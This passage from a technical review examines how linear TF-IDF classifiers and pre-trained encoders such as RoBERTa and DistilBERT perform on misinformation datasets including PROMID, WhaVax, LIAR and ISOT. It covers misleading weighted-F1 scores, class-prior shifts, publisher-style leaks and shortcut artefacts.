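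A TF-IDF classifier has many such details to use, because it gives rare words and letter sequences their own weights. Programs like LIBLINEAR also train it until it converges, whereas Khan and Misri trained their encoder for only four passes over the data. Some of the encoder's resilience could therefore come from short training rather than pre-training. Logistic regression also had a fairly weak regularization penalty (C = 10), and a stronger one might have reduced its losses.

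Khan and Misri found that their encoder became less confident when trained on wrong labels. With clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy, but with 20% random errors it was 12.3 points below. That would fit a model that had learned the general pattern and the error rate without memorising individual errors, but they did not measure memorisation. The training program also adjusts the model's confidence on held-back examples, which contained errors too, so confidence might have fallen in any case.

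They also trained the encoder on the 143 clean examples for 54 passes instead of 4. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance, but the probabilities became much less reliable, with the gap between confidence and accuracy growing from 7 to 21 points on their calibration measure.

### One misinformation tweet in 95

PROMID, a 2025 competition, is a harder test with rare labels. Shahi, Hegde and colleagues describe it in *Overview of the First Shared Task on Prompt Recovery for Misinformation Detection*. Teams had to detect misinformation in tweets about the war in Ukraine. The training set has 364 misinformation tweets and 34,174 others. The test set has 414 misinformation tweets and 2,000 others, so the share of misinformation rises from 1% to 17%.

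This change in the class prior alone can make the classifier miss misinformation. At the training prior, a tweet's words have to multiply the odds of misinformation by about 94 before the classifier flags it, although a factor of about five would be enough at the test prior. The uncorrected intercept is about 3 too low for the test set.

The organisers ranked entries by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes, weighted by each class's share of the test set. A rule that labels every tweet "not misinformation" scores 0.75, higher than one of the competing systems, which scored 0.72.

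Three teams' papers allow a closer look at the minority class:

- Ehrhart, Troncy and colleagues, in *Misinformation Detection in Russo-Ukrainian Conflict Tweets*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the official tweets. They then trained it again with 5,022 extra misinformation tweets from a project that tracks fact-checked claims. This second version won the competition.
- Saha, in *A Lightweight Contrastive System for Misinformation Detection in Social Media Tweets*, kept a smaller RoBERTa frozen and trained a small neural network on top of it, using equal numbers of misinformation and other tweets.
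- Wang, Zhang and Tan, in *Misinformation Detection in Social Media Texts and LLM Generated Text*, tried both logistic regression and a fine-tuned DeBERTa, another relative of BERT.

Wang and colleagues give only averages over the two classes. Few combinations of right and wrong answers on 2,414 tweets would produce those averages, so the table includes rough estimates of the values for misinformation, marked ≈.

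| Classifier | Misinformation precision | Misinformation recall | Misinformation F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not misinformation" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression (Wang and colleagues) | ≈ 0.5 | ≈ 0.35 | ≈ 0.4 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa (Wang and colleagues) | ≈ 0.8 | ≈ 0.2 | ≈ 0.3 | 0.81 |
| Frozen RoBERTa, balanced training (Saha) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
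| Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (Ehrhart and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| The same with extra tweets | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Logistic regression and DeBERTa have almost the same weighted F1, but logistic regression seems to find nearly twice as much misinformation while raising more false alarms. A lower threshold might have given DeBERTa a similar balance, so this does not make logistic regression the better classifier. Wang and colleagues' workflow also includes duplicating misinformation tweets until the classes are equal, but they do not make clear whether they did this for both models.

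Saha's system found 83% of the misinformation, while Ehrhart and colleagues' first model found 31% but had a higher weighted F1. Anyone choosing between them by weighted F1, the competition's measure, would pick the model that misses more than two thirds of the misinformation. However, more than half of the tweets that Saha's system flags are false alarms.

Ehrhart and colleagues' first model missed most of the misinformation even though they had weighted the classes in the loss and sampled misinformation tweets more often. They attribute this to overfitting on the 364 examples. Adding extra tweets raised recall to 56%, but the F1 for misinformation was only 0.70 on the test set, compared with 0.94 on their validation data. About 93% of the misinformation tweets in the enlarged dataset came from the extra source, so the model could do well in validation partly by recognising which collection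 a tweet came from, which would not help on the test set.

### How weighted F1 hides a failing classifier

*A Social Media Misinformation Detection Model Integrating Semantic and Twitter Features*, by Peng, Lin and Han, reports how one of their PROMID models changed during training. The model combines a fine-tuned ModernBERT with simple features such as the number of exclamation marks. They randomly duplicated misinformation examples in its training set until there were 15 times as many as before. Their validation set has 156 misinformation tweets and 14,646 others.

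| Passes through the training data | Misinformation precision | Misinformation recall | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.904 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.944 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.979 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.980 |

Weighted F1 kept improving while the model lost most of its ability to find misinformation. A rule that flags nothing would score 0.984 on this validation set, higher than the model scored at any point in training. Peng and colleagues noticed the falling recall and chose the version from the second training pass.

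Between the third and eighth passes, recall fell by two thirds and precision did not improve. If the model had only started giving all the tweets lower scores, precision would normally have risen as recall fell, so the model probably also got worse at ranking them. This would be expected if it was memorising repeated copies of a few hundred examples. That explanation fits what Tänzer and colleagues found about rare classes, although Peng and colleagues did not test it.

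Other entries are hard to judge for the same reason. In *Misinformation Detection using ML*, Sharma and Sharma conclude from a weighted F1 of 0.88 that their RoBERTa classifier does well on both classes, but their averages are consistent with a misinformation recall of only about 40%. In *Misinformation Detection in Multilingual Social Media Texts*, Trivedi and Mallikarjuna reached 0.90 with a small DeBERTa after adding rewritten copies of the misinformation tweets, but they don't report results for misinformation separately.

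Priyanshu's *Detecting 2022 Russo–Ukrainian Conflict Misinformation Using a Hybrid Transformer Approach* reports 94% recall and 87% precision. On the test set, those values would imply a weighted F1 of about 0.97, but the paper reports 0.918 and the official leaderboard lists 0.89. The 94% recall is therefore not good evidence that an encoder can solve the task.

### WhatsApp messages about vaccines

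Fine-tuning can also be less reliable than a linear classifier on a frozen encoder. In *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, dos Santos, Reis and colleagues collected 950 messages about vaccines from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil. Four medical professionals labelled each message, and 286 messages (30%) counted as misinformation because at least three of the four labelled them that way.

The team trained and tested each classifier repeatedly on different splits of the data. A logistic regression on the frozen features of BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, averaged a macro-F1 of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Fine-tuning BERTimbau gave an average of 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The averages are close, but the fine-tuned model's score depended much more on which messages were in its training set. A fine-tuned RoBERTa averaged only 0.58, not far above the 0.41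 from labelling every message "not misinformation".

These results are the opposite of those of Uddin and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning did clearly better with 512 labelled examples. Informal Portuguese messages full of abbreviations and typing errors may be harder to adapt to than their English datasets. Dos Santos and colleagues also blame the small number of examples and the mismatch between pre-training texts and WhatsApp messages.

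Better features helped more than fine-tuning. Logistic regression on frozen features from Qwen, a much larger language model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.79 and detected 71% of the misinformation. GPT-5.1, prompted with eight labelled examples and not trained further, had about the same macro-F1. It detected 94% of the misinformation but produced more false positives.

dos Santos and colleagues did not test a bag-of-words classifier, so their study says nothing about how TF-IDF would have compared. It does suggest that a linear classifier can work well on a small, moderately imbalanced dataset when its features come from a strong pre-trained model.

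The labels limit all of these models. The professionals split two against two on 84 messages, which are labelled "not misinformation" in the dataset. Nearly all the models also shared some errors. One message, in capitals and with many exclamation marks, accused a politician of genocide for refusing to buy vaccines. The professionals had not classed it as misinformation, but 18 of the 20 models did. Misinformation in this dataset has more capital letters and exclamation marks on average, so the models may have treated an angry style as a sign of falsehood.

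### Labels that the text cannot settle

Better features cannot help if the label cannot be determined from the text. Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, studied this problem on LIAR, a dataset of about 12,800 short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". They trained nine types of classifier using only the text of the statements, not the speaker or context. The best weighted F1 was 0.32 with six labels and 0.64 after they merged the labels into "real" and "fake".

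None of the nine is a pre-trained encoder. For comparison, Hasan and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which RoBERTa reached 62.0% accuracy on the two-label task. Their own support vector machine, which used word counts, reached 62.4%. With 1,283 test statements, chance can shift such a figure by almost three points either way, so the results rule out a large advantage for RoBERTa but not a small one. Both models did better than the roughly 56% accuracy of always answering "real", so the wording carries a little information about the ratings, whereas it carried none about the shuffled labels in Verma's control experiment.

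The training accuracies suggest what the classifiers learned instead:

| Classifier, six labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Support vector machine | 80.5% | 25.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.9% | 24.1% |
| AdaBoost (a combination of many simple rules) | 23.6% | 23.0% |

XGBoost memorised nearly all the training labels but was hardly more accurate on new statements than AdaBoost, which memorised almost none. Hasan and colleagues call the large gaps between training and test accuracy evidence of shortcut learning. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, they are evidence of overfitting, because a shortcut would still work on test statements from the same source. The classifiers may also use shortcuts, but this comparison cannot show whether they do.

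Majority-class prediction is harder to check because Hasan and colleagues don't report confusion matrices, which would show how often each classifier chose each label. On six labels, always predicting the most common one, "half-true", gives an accuracy of about 0.21 and a weighted F1 of 0.07. Logistic regression has an accuracy of 0.241 and a weighted F1 of 0.240. Because these two scores are so close, the classifier is unlikely to have given nearly every statement the same label.

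AdaBoost's result is more doubtful because its weighted F1 of 0.323, the highest of the nine classifiers, is well above its accuracy of 0.230. F1 also exceeds accuracy for six of the other classifiers, which is unusual for a weighted average. A coding error may have weighted each label by how often the classifier predicts it rather than by how often it occurs. That calculation would give a classifier that always answers "half-true" a score of 0.34, above the reported ceiling. The accuracies, between 22% and 26% for all nine, are therefore a safer basis for saying that the models stall.

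Hasan and colleagues also tested whether class imbalance was the cause, using SMOTE, which creates artificial minority examples by interpolating between real ones. The best F1 fell from 0.323 to 0.312. This is weak evidence, because the two scores belong to different classifiers and "pants on fire" is the only LIAR label that is much rarer than the rest. Still, balancing the classes could not add facts missing from the statements.

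### How firm the differences are

The encoder's advantage with few labels is the best-supported difference, although the estimate of that advantage comes from one specially prepared encoder on synthetic data. The advantage with wrong labels is less certain. Both models were trained on the same wrong labels, but the encoder also had a short training schedule, and nobody has shown that pre-training caused the advantage.

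Neither linear models nor encoders have been shown to be better for rare classes. Encoders can miss most of a minority class, as Ehrhart and colleagues' 31% recall shows. None of the PROMID papers reports average precision, so it is unknown whether a linear classifier would rank the same tweets better or worse. A fair test would train both models on the same human-labelled tweets, tune the penalty and training time for each, and compare their rankings before setting a threshold.

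On LIAR, linear models and pre-trained encoders seem to perform about equally, as expected when the text does not contain the answer. A study that compared a linear model with a current encoder on the same splits could still find a difference of a few points. A higher score for the encoder might come from recognising speakers or topics, so it would not show that the encoder could tell true statements from false ones.

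## A fake-news corpus taken apart

Scores on LIAR are low, but published classifiers routinely reach 99% accuracy on the ISOT "Fake and Real News" corpus, the source of several earlier examples. Verma doubted that these scores measure an ability to tell true news from false. To find out what they do measure, the audit used only simple linear classifiers and varied the data and the tests.

### Labels that follow the publisher

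The corpus contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. Most are about US politics in 2016 and 2017. Cultural Cartography's *corpus_isot_fake_news*, which documents a slightly smaller copy of the corpus, names PolitiFact and Wikipedia as the basis for the labels.

Every real article in the corpus comes from Reuters, and none of the fake ones do. A rule that recognises Reuters would therefore label the articles as well as a rule that checks facts, and the training data give no reason to prefer one to the other. Adding more articles from the same publishers would not distinguish the two rules. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained to tell stars from moons had the same problem.

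Verma trained four linear classifiers on TF-IDF values for single words and word pairs: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, multinomial naive Bayes and a passive–aggressive classifier. The passive–aggressive classifier goes through the texts one at a time and changes its weights only if a text is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. It did best on a random split, with an F1 of 0.9905 for "fake", and made 68 mistakes on 7,766 test articles, 24 of them false alarms. Its lead over the support vector machine could easily be due to chance, and even naive Bayes reached an F1 of 0.956.

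### Three leaks

A leak is information that lets a classifier predict the label without solving the task. The most obvious leak in ISOT is the subject field. Real articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake articles have one of six other subjects. A logistic regression given only this field got an F1 of 1.000.

Another leak is the agency's name, which appears in 99.2% of the real articles. The third is duplication, with 6,026 duplicate texts among the fake articles and 225 among the real ones. After a random split, 1,739 of 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appear word for word in the training set, so a classifier can get them right by memorising them.

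| What logistic regression reads | F1 for "fake" |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and body, uncleaned | 0.9935 |
| Title and body without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Title and body without the agency's name | 0.9886 |
| Title and body without either | 0.9814 |

Closing all three leaks lowers F1 by only 1.2 points compared with the uncleaned text, though the shortfall from a perfect score nearly triples, from 0.65 to 1.86 points. The resulting F1 of 0.98 is still implausibly high for a program that has no access to facts beyond the article.

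A program error, such as leaking test labels into training, could also produce such a score. This is unlikely, because the run with shuffled labels scored at chance level. That control cannot detect artefacts, however, because shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the text, including the link with the publisher's style.

### A house style spread over thousands of words

In the cleaned logistic regression, the terms weighted most strongly toward real articles include "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox", all conventions of newswire writing. The terms weighted most strongly toward fake articles include "video", "watch", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from the way websites embed media and credit pictures. Neither group has much to do with whether a story is true.

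Verma then removed the highest-weighted words from the vocabulary, along with every word pair that contained them. F1 was 0.976 without the top 10 words, 0.960 without the top 100, and still 0.926 without the top 1,000. Banning words is therefore not a practical way to clean this corpus. The result also fits the earlier calculation about a house style of 100 words and phrases.

Other changes to the features made even less difference. Nine variants, with vocabularies from 5,000 to 175,406 entries, had F1 scores between 0.977 and 0.984, and the smallest vocabulary did best. Using titles alone still gave an F1 of 0.927.

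The learning curve is also steep:

| Training articles | F1 for "fake" |
|---|---|
| 135 | 0.680 |
| 271 | 0.870 |
| 543 | 0.933 |
| 2,717 | 0.958 |
| 27,177 | 0.981 |

The first value is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that calls every article fake would score 0.631. But training on 543 articles, 2% of the training set, is enough to reach 95% of the final F1.

Verma reads the classifier's quick learning as a sign that the task requires no real inference, which seems right. Quick learning alone doesn't show that the signal is spurious, because a classifier can also learn to sort sports from business news with a few hundred examples. The evidence that it's spurious is stronger here because the weights also point to editorial routine.

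### Changing the topics

If the classifiers rely on style and subject matter, they should do worse when these change. Verma tested this with a topic-disjoint split, in which no subject label appears in both the training pool and the test set. The training pool takes its real articles from Reuters's "politicsNews" and its fake articles from "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test set takes its real articles from "worldnews" and its fake articles from "Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east". It contains 11,024 articles, 11.9% of them fake, whereas the random test set was 46.1% fake.

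To see whether a pre-trained encoder would do better, Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, on the same articles and splits. The best-threshold F1 in the table is the highest F1 that any threshold could give on the test set. Finding that threshold requires the test labels, so a real user could not count on reaching that score.

| Measure | Passive–aggressive, random split | Passive–aggressive, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
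|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, default threshold | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| F1, best threshold | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.9997 | 0.8023 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

DistilBERT is slightly better than the linear classifier on the random split and clearly worse on new topics. Its average precision falls by 12.9 points between the random split and new topics, compared with 5.2 for the linear classifier. Across five training runs with different random seeds, its average precision on new topics had a mean of 0.861 and a standard deviation of 0.057. Even the best run, at 0.923, scored below the linear classifier.

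The F1 gap between DistilBERT and the linear classifier is 55 points at the default threshold but only 9 points at their best thresholds. Most of DistilBERT's deficit at the default threshold therefore comes from scores that are too high overall, and the rest from worse ranking. At that threshold, it flags 99.9% of the fake articles but also about 77% of the real ones. The linear classifier flags 95% of the fake articles and 5.5% of the real ones.

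Splitting the data by date had almost no effect on performance. When Verma trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones, average precision was 0.9964 for the linear classifier and 0.9999 for DistilBERT. The publishers and their house styles stayed the same over the period, so the shortcut kept working. This test would have hidden the classifiers' reliance on the shortcut, even though testing on later data is usually a sensible way to imitate real use.

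### How much of the fall is due to the class prior

The new test set differs from the random one in two ways, since the topics have changed and fake articles have become much rarer. F1 depends on both. If a classifier has recall r and flags a share f of the real articles, its precision in a test set with a share π of fake articles is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

To remove the effect of the prior, Verma calculated a prior-matched F1. Verma kept all the fake test articles, randomly sampled the real ones so that 46.1% of the articles were fake again, and averaged F1 over 20 such samples. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes a formula that avoids resampling by computing precision as if the test set had a chosen class ratio. For the linear classifier on new topics, the formula gives an F1 of 0.943, the same as Verma's resampling.

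The formula also allows the opposite calculation, in which the class prior changes but the classifier's error rates do not. The table combines both.

| Error rates | F1 with 46% fake | F1 with 12% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Passive–aggressive, from the random split | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Passive–aggressive, from new topics | 0.943 | 0.807 |
| DistilBERT, from the random split | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| DistilBERT, from new topics | 0.689 | 0.259 |
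| Everything labelled fake | 0.631 | 0.213 |

Verma attributes most of the linear classifier's 18-point fall in F1 to the changed prior and a badly placed threshold, because matching the prior brings F1 back up to 0.943. The fall can also be divided by changing one factor at a time. The changed prior alone would have lowered F1 by less than two points, and the changed error rates alone by about five. The rest comes from the two together, because the classifier now flags 5.5% of real articles, up from 0.6%, and there are more than seven real articles for every fake one, which produces many false alarms.

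Prior-matched F1 still uses the default threshold, so it does not measure ranking on its own. DistilBERT scores 0.689, barely above the 0.631 for labelling everything fake, although its ranking is far better than chance.

Verma relies on average precision to measure ranking and wrongly describes it as immune to the change in prior. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example in which the share of positives drops from 50% to 1% while each class keeps the same score distribution. ROC-AUC stays at 0.866, but average precision falls from 0.884 to 0.354.

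Verma's audit still shows a real loss in ranking quality on new topics. The test set for the split by date has 11.3% fake articles, about the same share as the topic split, yet average precision there hardly changed, so a nearly perfect ranking can evidently survive this change in prior. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the prior, also fell on new topics. The linear classifier now ranks a randomly chosen pair of one real and one fake article in the wrong order 1.3% of the time, up from 0.05%, and DistilBERT does so 3.5% of the time. The losses of 5.2 and 12.9 points partly reflect the small share of fake articles in the test set, and the same rankings would show smaller losses with equal classes. The comparison between the two models is fair because both were tested on the same set.

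### Why DistilBERT called most real news fake

One possible reason is that most of the training articles were fake. Verma does not report the class shares in the topic-disjoint training pool, but they can be estimated from the sizes of the splits. About 17,900 of the 38,826 cleaned articles are fake, and about 1,310 of these are in the test set. This leaves roughly 16,600 fake articles among the 27,802 used for training and validation, or about 60%. DistilBERT may have defaulted to the more common label on unfamiliar articles, as a linear classifier does when the words give no evidence.

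The audit doesn't prove this, and some of its results fit the idea poorly. The linear classifier learned from the same articles, with the same majority, but flagged only 5.5% of the real articles in the test set as fake. A 60% majority also adds only 0.4 on the logit scale. In a later experiment, all the models tended to label unfamiliar text "fake", even though 54% of the training articles were real.

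DistilBERT could instead have learned to recognise Reuters's reporting on US politics and to treat everything else as fake. The real test articles are all world news, so it would label them fake whichever class was larger in training. To tell the two explanations apart, one could remove fake articles from the training pool until "real" is the majority. If DistilBERT then labelled most of the test articles real, the training majority would be the more likely cause. Verma did not run this experiment.

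### Moving to other collections

The topic split doesn't change the source of the real articles, because Reuters wrote all of them. Verma therefore trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR, with its six ratings merged into "real" and "fake".

| Model trained on ISOT | Accuracy on LIAR | ROC-AUC | Share labelled "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "real" | 56% | 0.50 | 0% |
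| Logistic regression | 51% | 0.540 | 64% |
| Passive–aggressive | 52% | 0.562 | 66% |
| DistilBERT | 54% | 0.569 | 58% |

All three models are less accurate than a baseline that always answers "real". They rank statements slightly better than chance, and the difference is larger than sampling error would explain but far too small to be useful. A lack of shared vocabulary doesn't explain the poor results, since every LIAR statement contains at least one term that the linear classifiers had learned.

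LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT's articles, and even classifiers trained on LIAR do little better than the majority baseline. Any text-only classifier would probably do poorly on LIAR, so the poor result doesn't show how much of the failure is due to ISOT.

Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, ran the test on full articles. Their BERT, trained on ISOT, had a macro-F1 of 0.999 on other ISOT articles but 0.354 on a fake-news dataset from the competition site Kaggle. A rule that gives every article the same label would get the same macro-F1 at the accuracy they report. The Kaggle articles are mostly political, like those in ISOT, so a change of subject probably doesn't fully explain the drop. BERT scored 0.224 on FakeNewsNet, a collection with a lot of entertainment news. Only about a quarter of those articles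 are fake, and BERT's accuracy was 28.5%, so it must have labeled most of them fake.

Kishi and colleagues blame ISOT's use of a single source, Reuters, for real news. They don't mention removing the agency's name when they describe their text cleaning, so their BERT may have learned that any article without it is fake. Transfer in the other direction was much better, with a BERT trained on NELA-GT-2019, a large news collection whose labels rate publishers rather than articles, reaching 0.961 on ISOT. This is what one would expect if ISOT's labels also effectively rate publishers.

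### Is the encoder really more fragile?

The audit's most surprising result is that the model that did better on the random split did worse on new topics. Verma concludes that extra capacity makes a model better at exploiting the shortcut. The evidence is one small encoder, trained on one corpus with a standard recipe and no hyperparameter tuning.

The linear classifiers received only letters and apostrophes, while DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits. Verma argues that this difference favours DistilBERT and so cannot explain why it did worse. But punctuation and number formats are part of a publisher's house style, so they may have given DistilBERT additional artefacts to rely on. DistilBERT's input was also limited to the first 256 word pieces of each article. Verma found that doubling this limit made no difference on the random split, but did not repeat the check on new topics.

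Subject labels in ISOT correlate with particular websites and periods, so splitting by topic also changes the mix of sources and dates. The resulting loss in performance may also underestimate the loss on real news from an unfamiliar publisher, because the test set still contains articles in Reuters's style.

Other experiments only partly support the idea that encoders are more fragile. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) tested classifiers on the 2018 version of NELA, with titles as the only input. When no publisher appeared in both the training and the evaluation data, logistic regression fell from 77% accuracy to 67% and RoBERTa from 85% to 70%. The encoder lost more, as in Verma's audit, but it was still more accurate.

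The difference seems to disappear when the models are tested on other datasets. In *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) trained several models on ISOT and tested them on nine other datasets, averaging F1 separately over general-interest and single-topic datasets. Logistic regression, BERT and DeBERTa all scored 0.99 or more on ISOT itself, but their averages on the other datasets were between 0.46 and 0.49.

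There is therefore some evidence beyond ISOT that the encoder loses more, but none for the reversed order. The best-supported finding is that a near-perfect score on ISOT reveals little about either kind of model.

### Checks that take minutes

Verma's whole study of linear classifiers took about twelve minutes on one ordinary processor, and the DistilBERT runs took longer but needed only a laptop's graphics card. The audit recommends several checks for anyone who uses ISOT or a corpus built in a similar way:

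- **Metadata only.** Train a classifier on the fields that accompany the text, such as subject or date. If it does well, those fields must stay out of the input. A poor score does not clear the text itself, which can still contain the publisher's style.
- **Small sample.** Train on 1% or 2% of the data. A high score means that the signal is easy to learn, and someone then has to read the weights to judge whether it is also the right signal.
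- **Duplicates.** Count the test texts that also occur in training before removing them. Verma looked only for exact copies, so lightly rewritten articles may have remained.
- **Topics or publishers kept apart.** Report a split in which the training and test data share no topics, or better, no publishers. ISOT does not allow the second option for real news, since it has only one publisher.
- **Class prior.** If the share of fake articles differs between tests, report F1 at a matched prior as well as at the actual one. Average precision needs the same care, and ROC-AUC can accompany it.

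These checks are needed even after careful validation on the original topics. Over the five runs of the topic-disjoint experiment, DistilBERT's F1 averaged 0.9999 on validation articles from the training subjects but 0.26 on the new topics.

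## Shortcuts across misinformation datasets and detectors

ISOT might be an unusual case, because few collections take all their real news from one agency. Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2025) looked for similar faults across the field in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*. They collected 75 misinformation datasets and closely examined 45, of which 36 contain claims of one or two sentences and 9 contain longer texts, mostly news articles.

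### Predicting truth from forty words or a date

For each dataset, Thibault and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether a text was true or false using only the dataset's 40 most common words, excluding stop words such as "the" and "of". A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the label. It can use combinations of words, so it is not a linear classifier. Forty common words should carry little information about whether a claim is true, so a high score suggests a correlation that comes from how the data were collected.

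Thibault and colleagues also trained random forests on only the date of each text. For tweets, they used the first three digits of the ID number, which depend on the posting time. On either test, guessing in proportion to the class shares gives a macro-F1 of about 50%. The table lists the 12 of 34 datasets that they flagged on the word test.

| Dataset | Texts | Macro-F1 from 40 words | Macro-F1 from the date |
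|---|---|---|---|
| BanFakeNews | Articles | 91.8% | 98.3% |
| ISOT | Articles | 91.8% | 87.7% |
| TI-CNN | Articles | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| IFND | Claims | 82.2% | not tested |
| MM-COVID | Claims | 77.1% | not tested |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | Articles | 72.2% | not tested |
| TruthSeeker2023 | Claims | 66.8% | not tested |
| Twitter16 | Claims | 66.4% | 95.9% |
| Celebrity | Articles | 64.0% | not tested |
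| Twitter15 | Claims | 62.2% | 85.6% |
| CT-FAN | Articles | 62.2% | not tested |
| CoAID | Claims | 60.9% | 48.3% |

In the TruthSeeker dataset, some politicians' names are strongly correlated with the label. The dataset has almost equal numbers of true and false tweets, but "Biden" appears in 10,620 false tweets and only 44 true ones, and "Harris" appears in 2,584 false tweets and no true ones. "Trump" is more mixed, with 3,651 false tweets and 6,229 true ones. A logistic regression that used only the word "Biden" would give every tweet containing it a 99.6% probability of being false. If it used only "Harris", the word's weight would grow without limit during training unless it was penalized. Either classifier would label an accurate tweet about that politician's travel plans as false if it contained the name.

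In IFND, a collection of Indian news, the word "fact" occurs in 9,367 false items and 17 true ones. The false items probably include many headlines from fact-checking sites. If so, a classifier that relies on this word would be detecting fact-checks rather than false claims.

Ten of the 19 datasets in the date test scored above 60%, including several that had passed the word test. If the false posts in a dataset come from one news event and the true posts from another, the date separates them, and so do the names and places in that week's news. On Twitter16, the date alone gives a macro-F1 of 95.9%. GPT-4, which was not trained on the dataset and classified each claim from its text, scored 55.8%. A classifier could therefore beat GPT-4 by learning which events go with which label, without assessing whether any claim is true.

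A classifier may rely little on a cue that predicts the labels in its dataset. In ISOT, for example, the date predicts the labels well, yet the classifiers that Verma trained on earlier articles did almost as well on later ones.

Passing the word test is weak evidence that a dataset is sound. Many of the datasets that passed scored well below 50%, which happens when a classifier gives nearly every text the same label. LIAR scored 39.5%, exactly what a rule that labels every claim true would get at LIAR's class shares. FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, scored 41.3%, which also matches such a rule. Most short claims contain few of the 40 words, so the forests had little information and defaulted to the majority class. The test would also miss a cue, such as the word "miracle" in the health posts, that improves the ranking without moving any text past the threshold. The test leaves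 out stop words too, although Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, found that stop words alone can predict labels significantly better than chance.

Failing the test also doesn't prove that a trained classifier relies on the words in question. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) introduces a way to check this for encoders. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of "never", and a program keeps those with a statistical link to a label. Another language model then edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning. If the encoder then gives the linked label a lower probability, it was using the pattern. On MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. On film reviews and other sentiment data, the method found no pattern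 that the encoders relied on.

For a linear classifier, this check needs no rewriting, because a word's weight already shows how much it adds to the score. Nobody has applied either check across the 12 flagged datasets, so the word test shows which shortcuts are available but not which ones classifiers use.

### Half of the claims need outside evidence

Thibault and colleagues also asked whether anyone could determine from a claim's text if it is true. Eight annotators judged 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, about 42 from each, and sorted them into three groups:

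- **Assessable as it stands.** "Bill Clinton death ruled a homicide, death by poison" names the person and the event, and Clinton is known to be alive.
- **Assessable after a web search.** A claim that Spanish law lets people go running during the state of alarm doesn't identify the law, but a search could find it.
- **Not assessable.** A claim that cases of COVID-19 are rising only because testing is rising gives neither a place nor a time, and it could be true of one country and false of another.

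All eight annotators, and a language model doing the same task, found at least half of the claims impossible to assess without a search. Even with a search, most of the datasets fell short of 75% assessable claims, a standard that Thibault and colleagues call generous. The exact shares are uncertain because pairs of annotators agreed on only 77% of claims. A majority vote doesn't settle these disagreements, since one annotator may correctly notice a second possible meaning that the others missed.

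The share is probably even higher for a linear classifier. The annotators asked whether a system with general knowledge could judge the claim. A linear classifier trained on labelled posts has no general knowledge, so it cannot reject the claim about Clinton on the grounds that he is alive.

Claims that can't be judged from their text distort comparisons between classifiers. Suppose a test set has 1,000 claims, half of them true, and the text gives no evidence about 500 of them. A perfect judge who sees only the text gets the other 500 right and guesses about half of these correctly, which gives 75% accuracy. A classifier that ignores what the claims mean but follows an artefact that matches 80% of the labels gets 80%, so a developer who relies on the test score will choose the classifier. On data without the artefact, the judge still gets 75%, while the classifier drops to 50%.

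If a share u of the claims is unanswerable and the classes are equal, no classifier that relies only on meaning can expect an accuracy above

$$1-\frac{u}{2}$$

As the share of unanswerable claims rises, this ceiling falls and a classifier can gain more from an artefact. Training also favours shortcuts, because an artefact or a memorised word can reduce the loss on an unanswerable claim and better understanding cannot. Thibault and colleagues conclude that comparisons on such data may identify "the best shortcut learner" instead of the method that generalises best.

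Some evidence links unanswerable claims to difficulty. Across datasets, the share of assessable claims correlated at 0.56 with the macro-F1 of GPT-4o with web search. But assessability hardly predicted whether the model would be right about an individual claim. Guesses about unassessable claims are sometimes correct, and datasets with many vague claims may also be harder for other reasons.

Longer texts give more context, and a language model rated them assessable more often than short claims. ISOT passes this assessability test easily but fails the word and date tests, so collecting claims that a reader can check does not by itself remove artefacts.

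### What happens when a cue reverses

Unlike the tests so far, which measure datasets, *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures detectors. It trains them on data where a cue matches the label and tests them on data where the cue points to the opposite label. It uses 14 existing misinformation datasets and two new ones.

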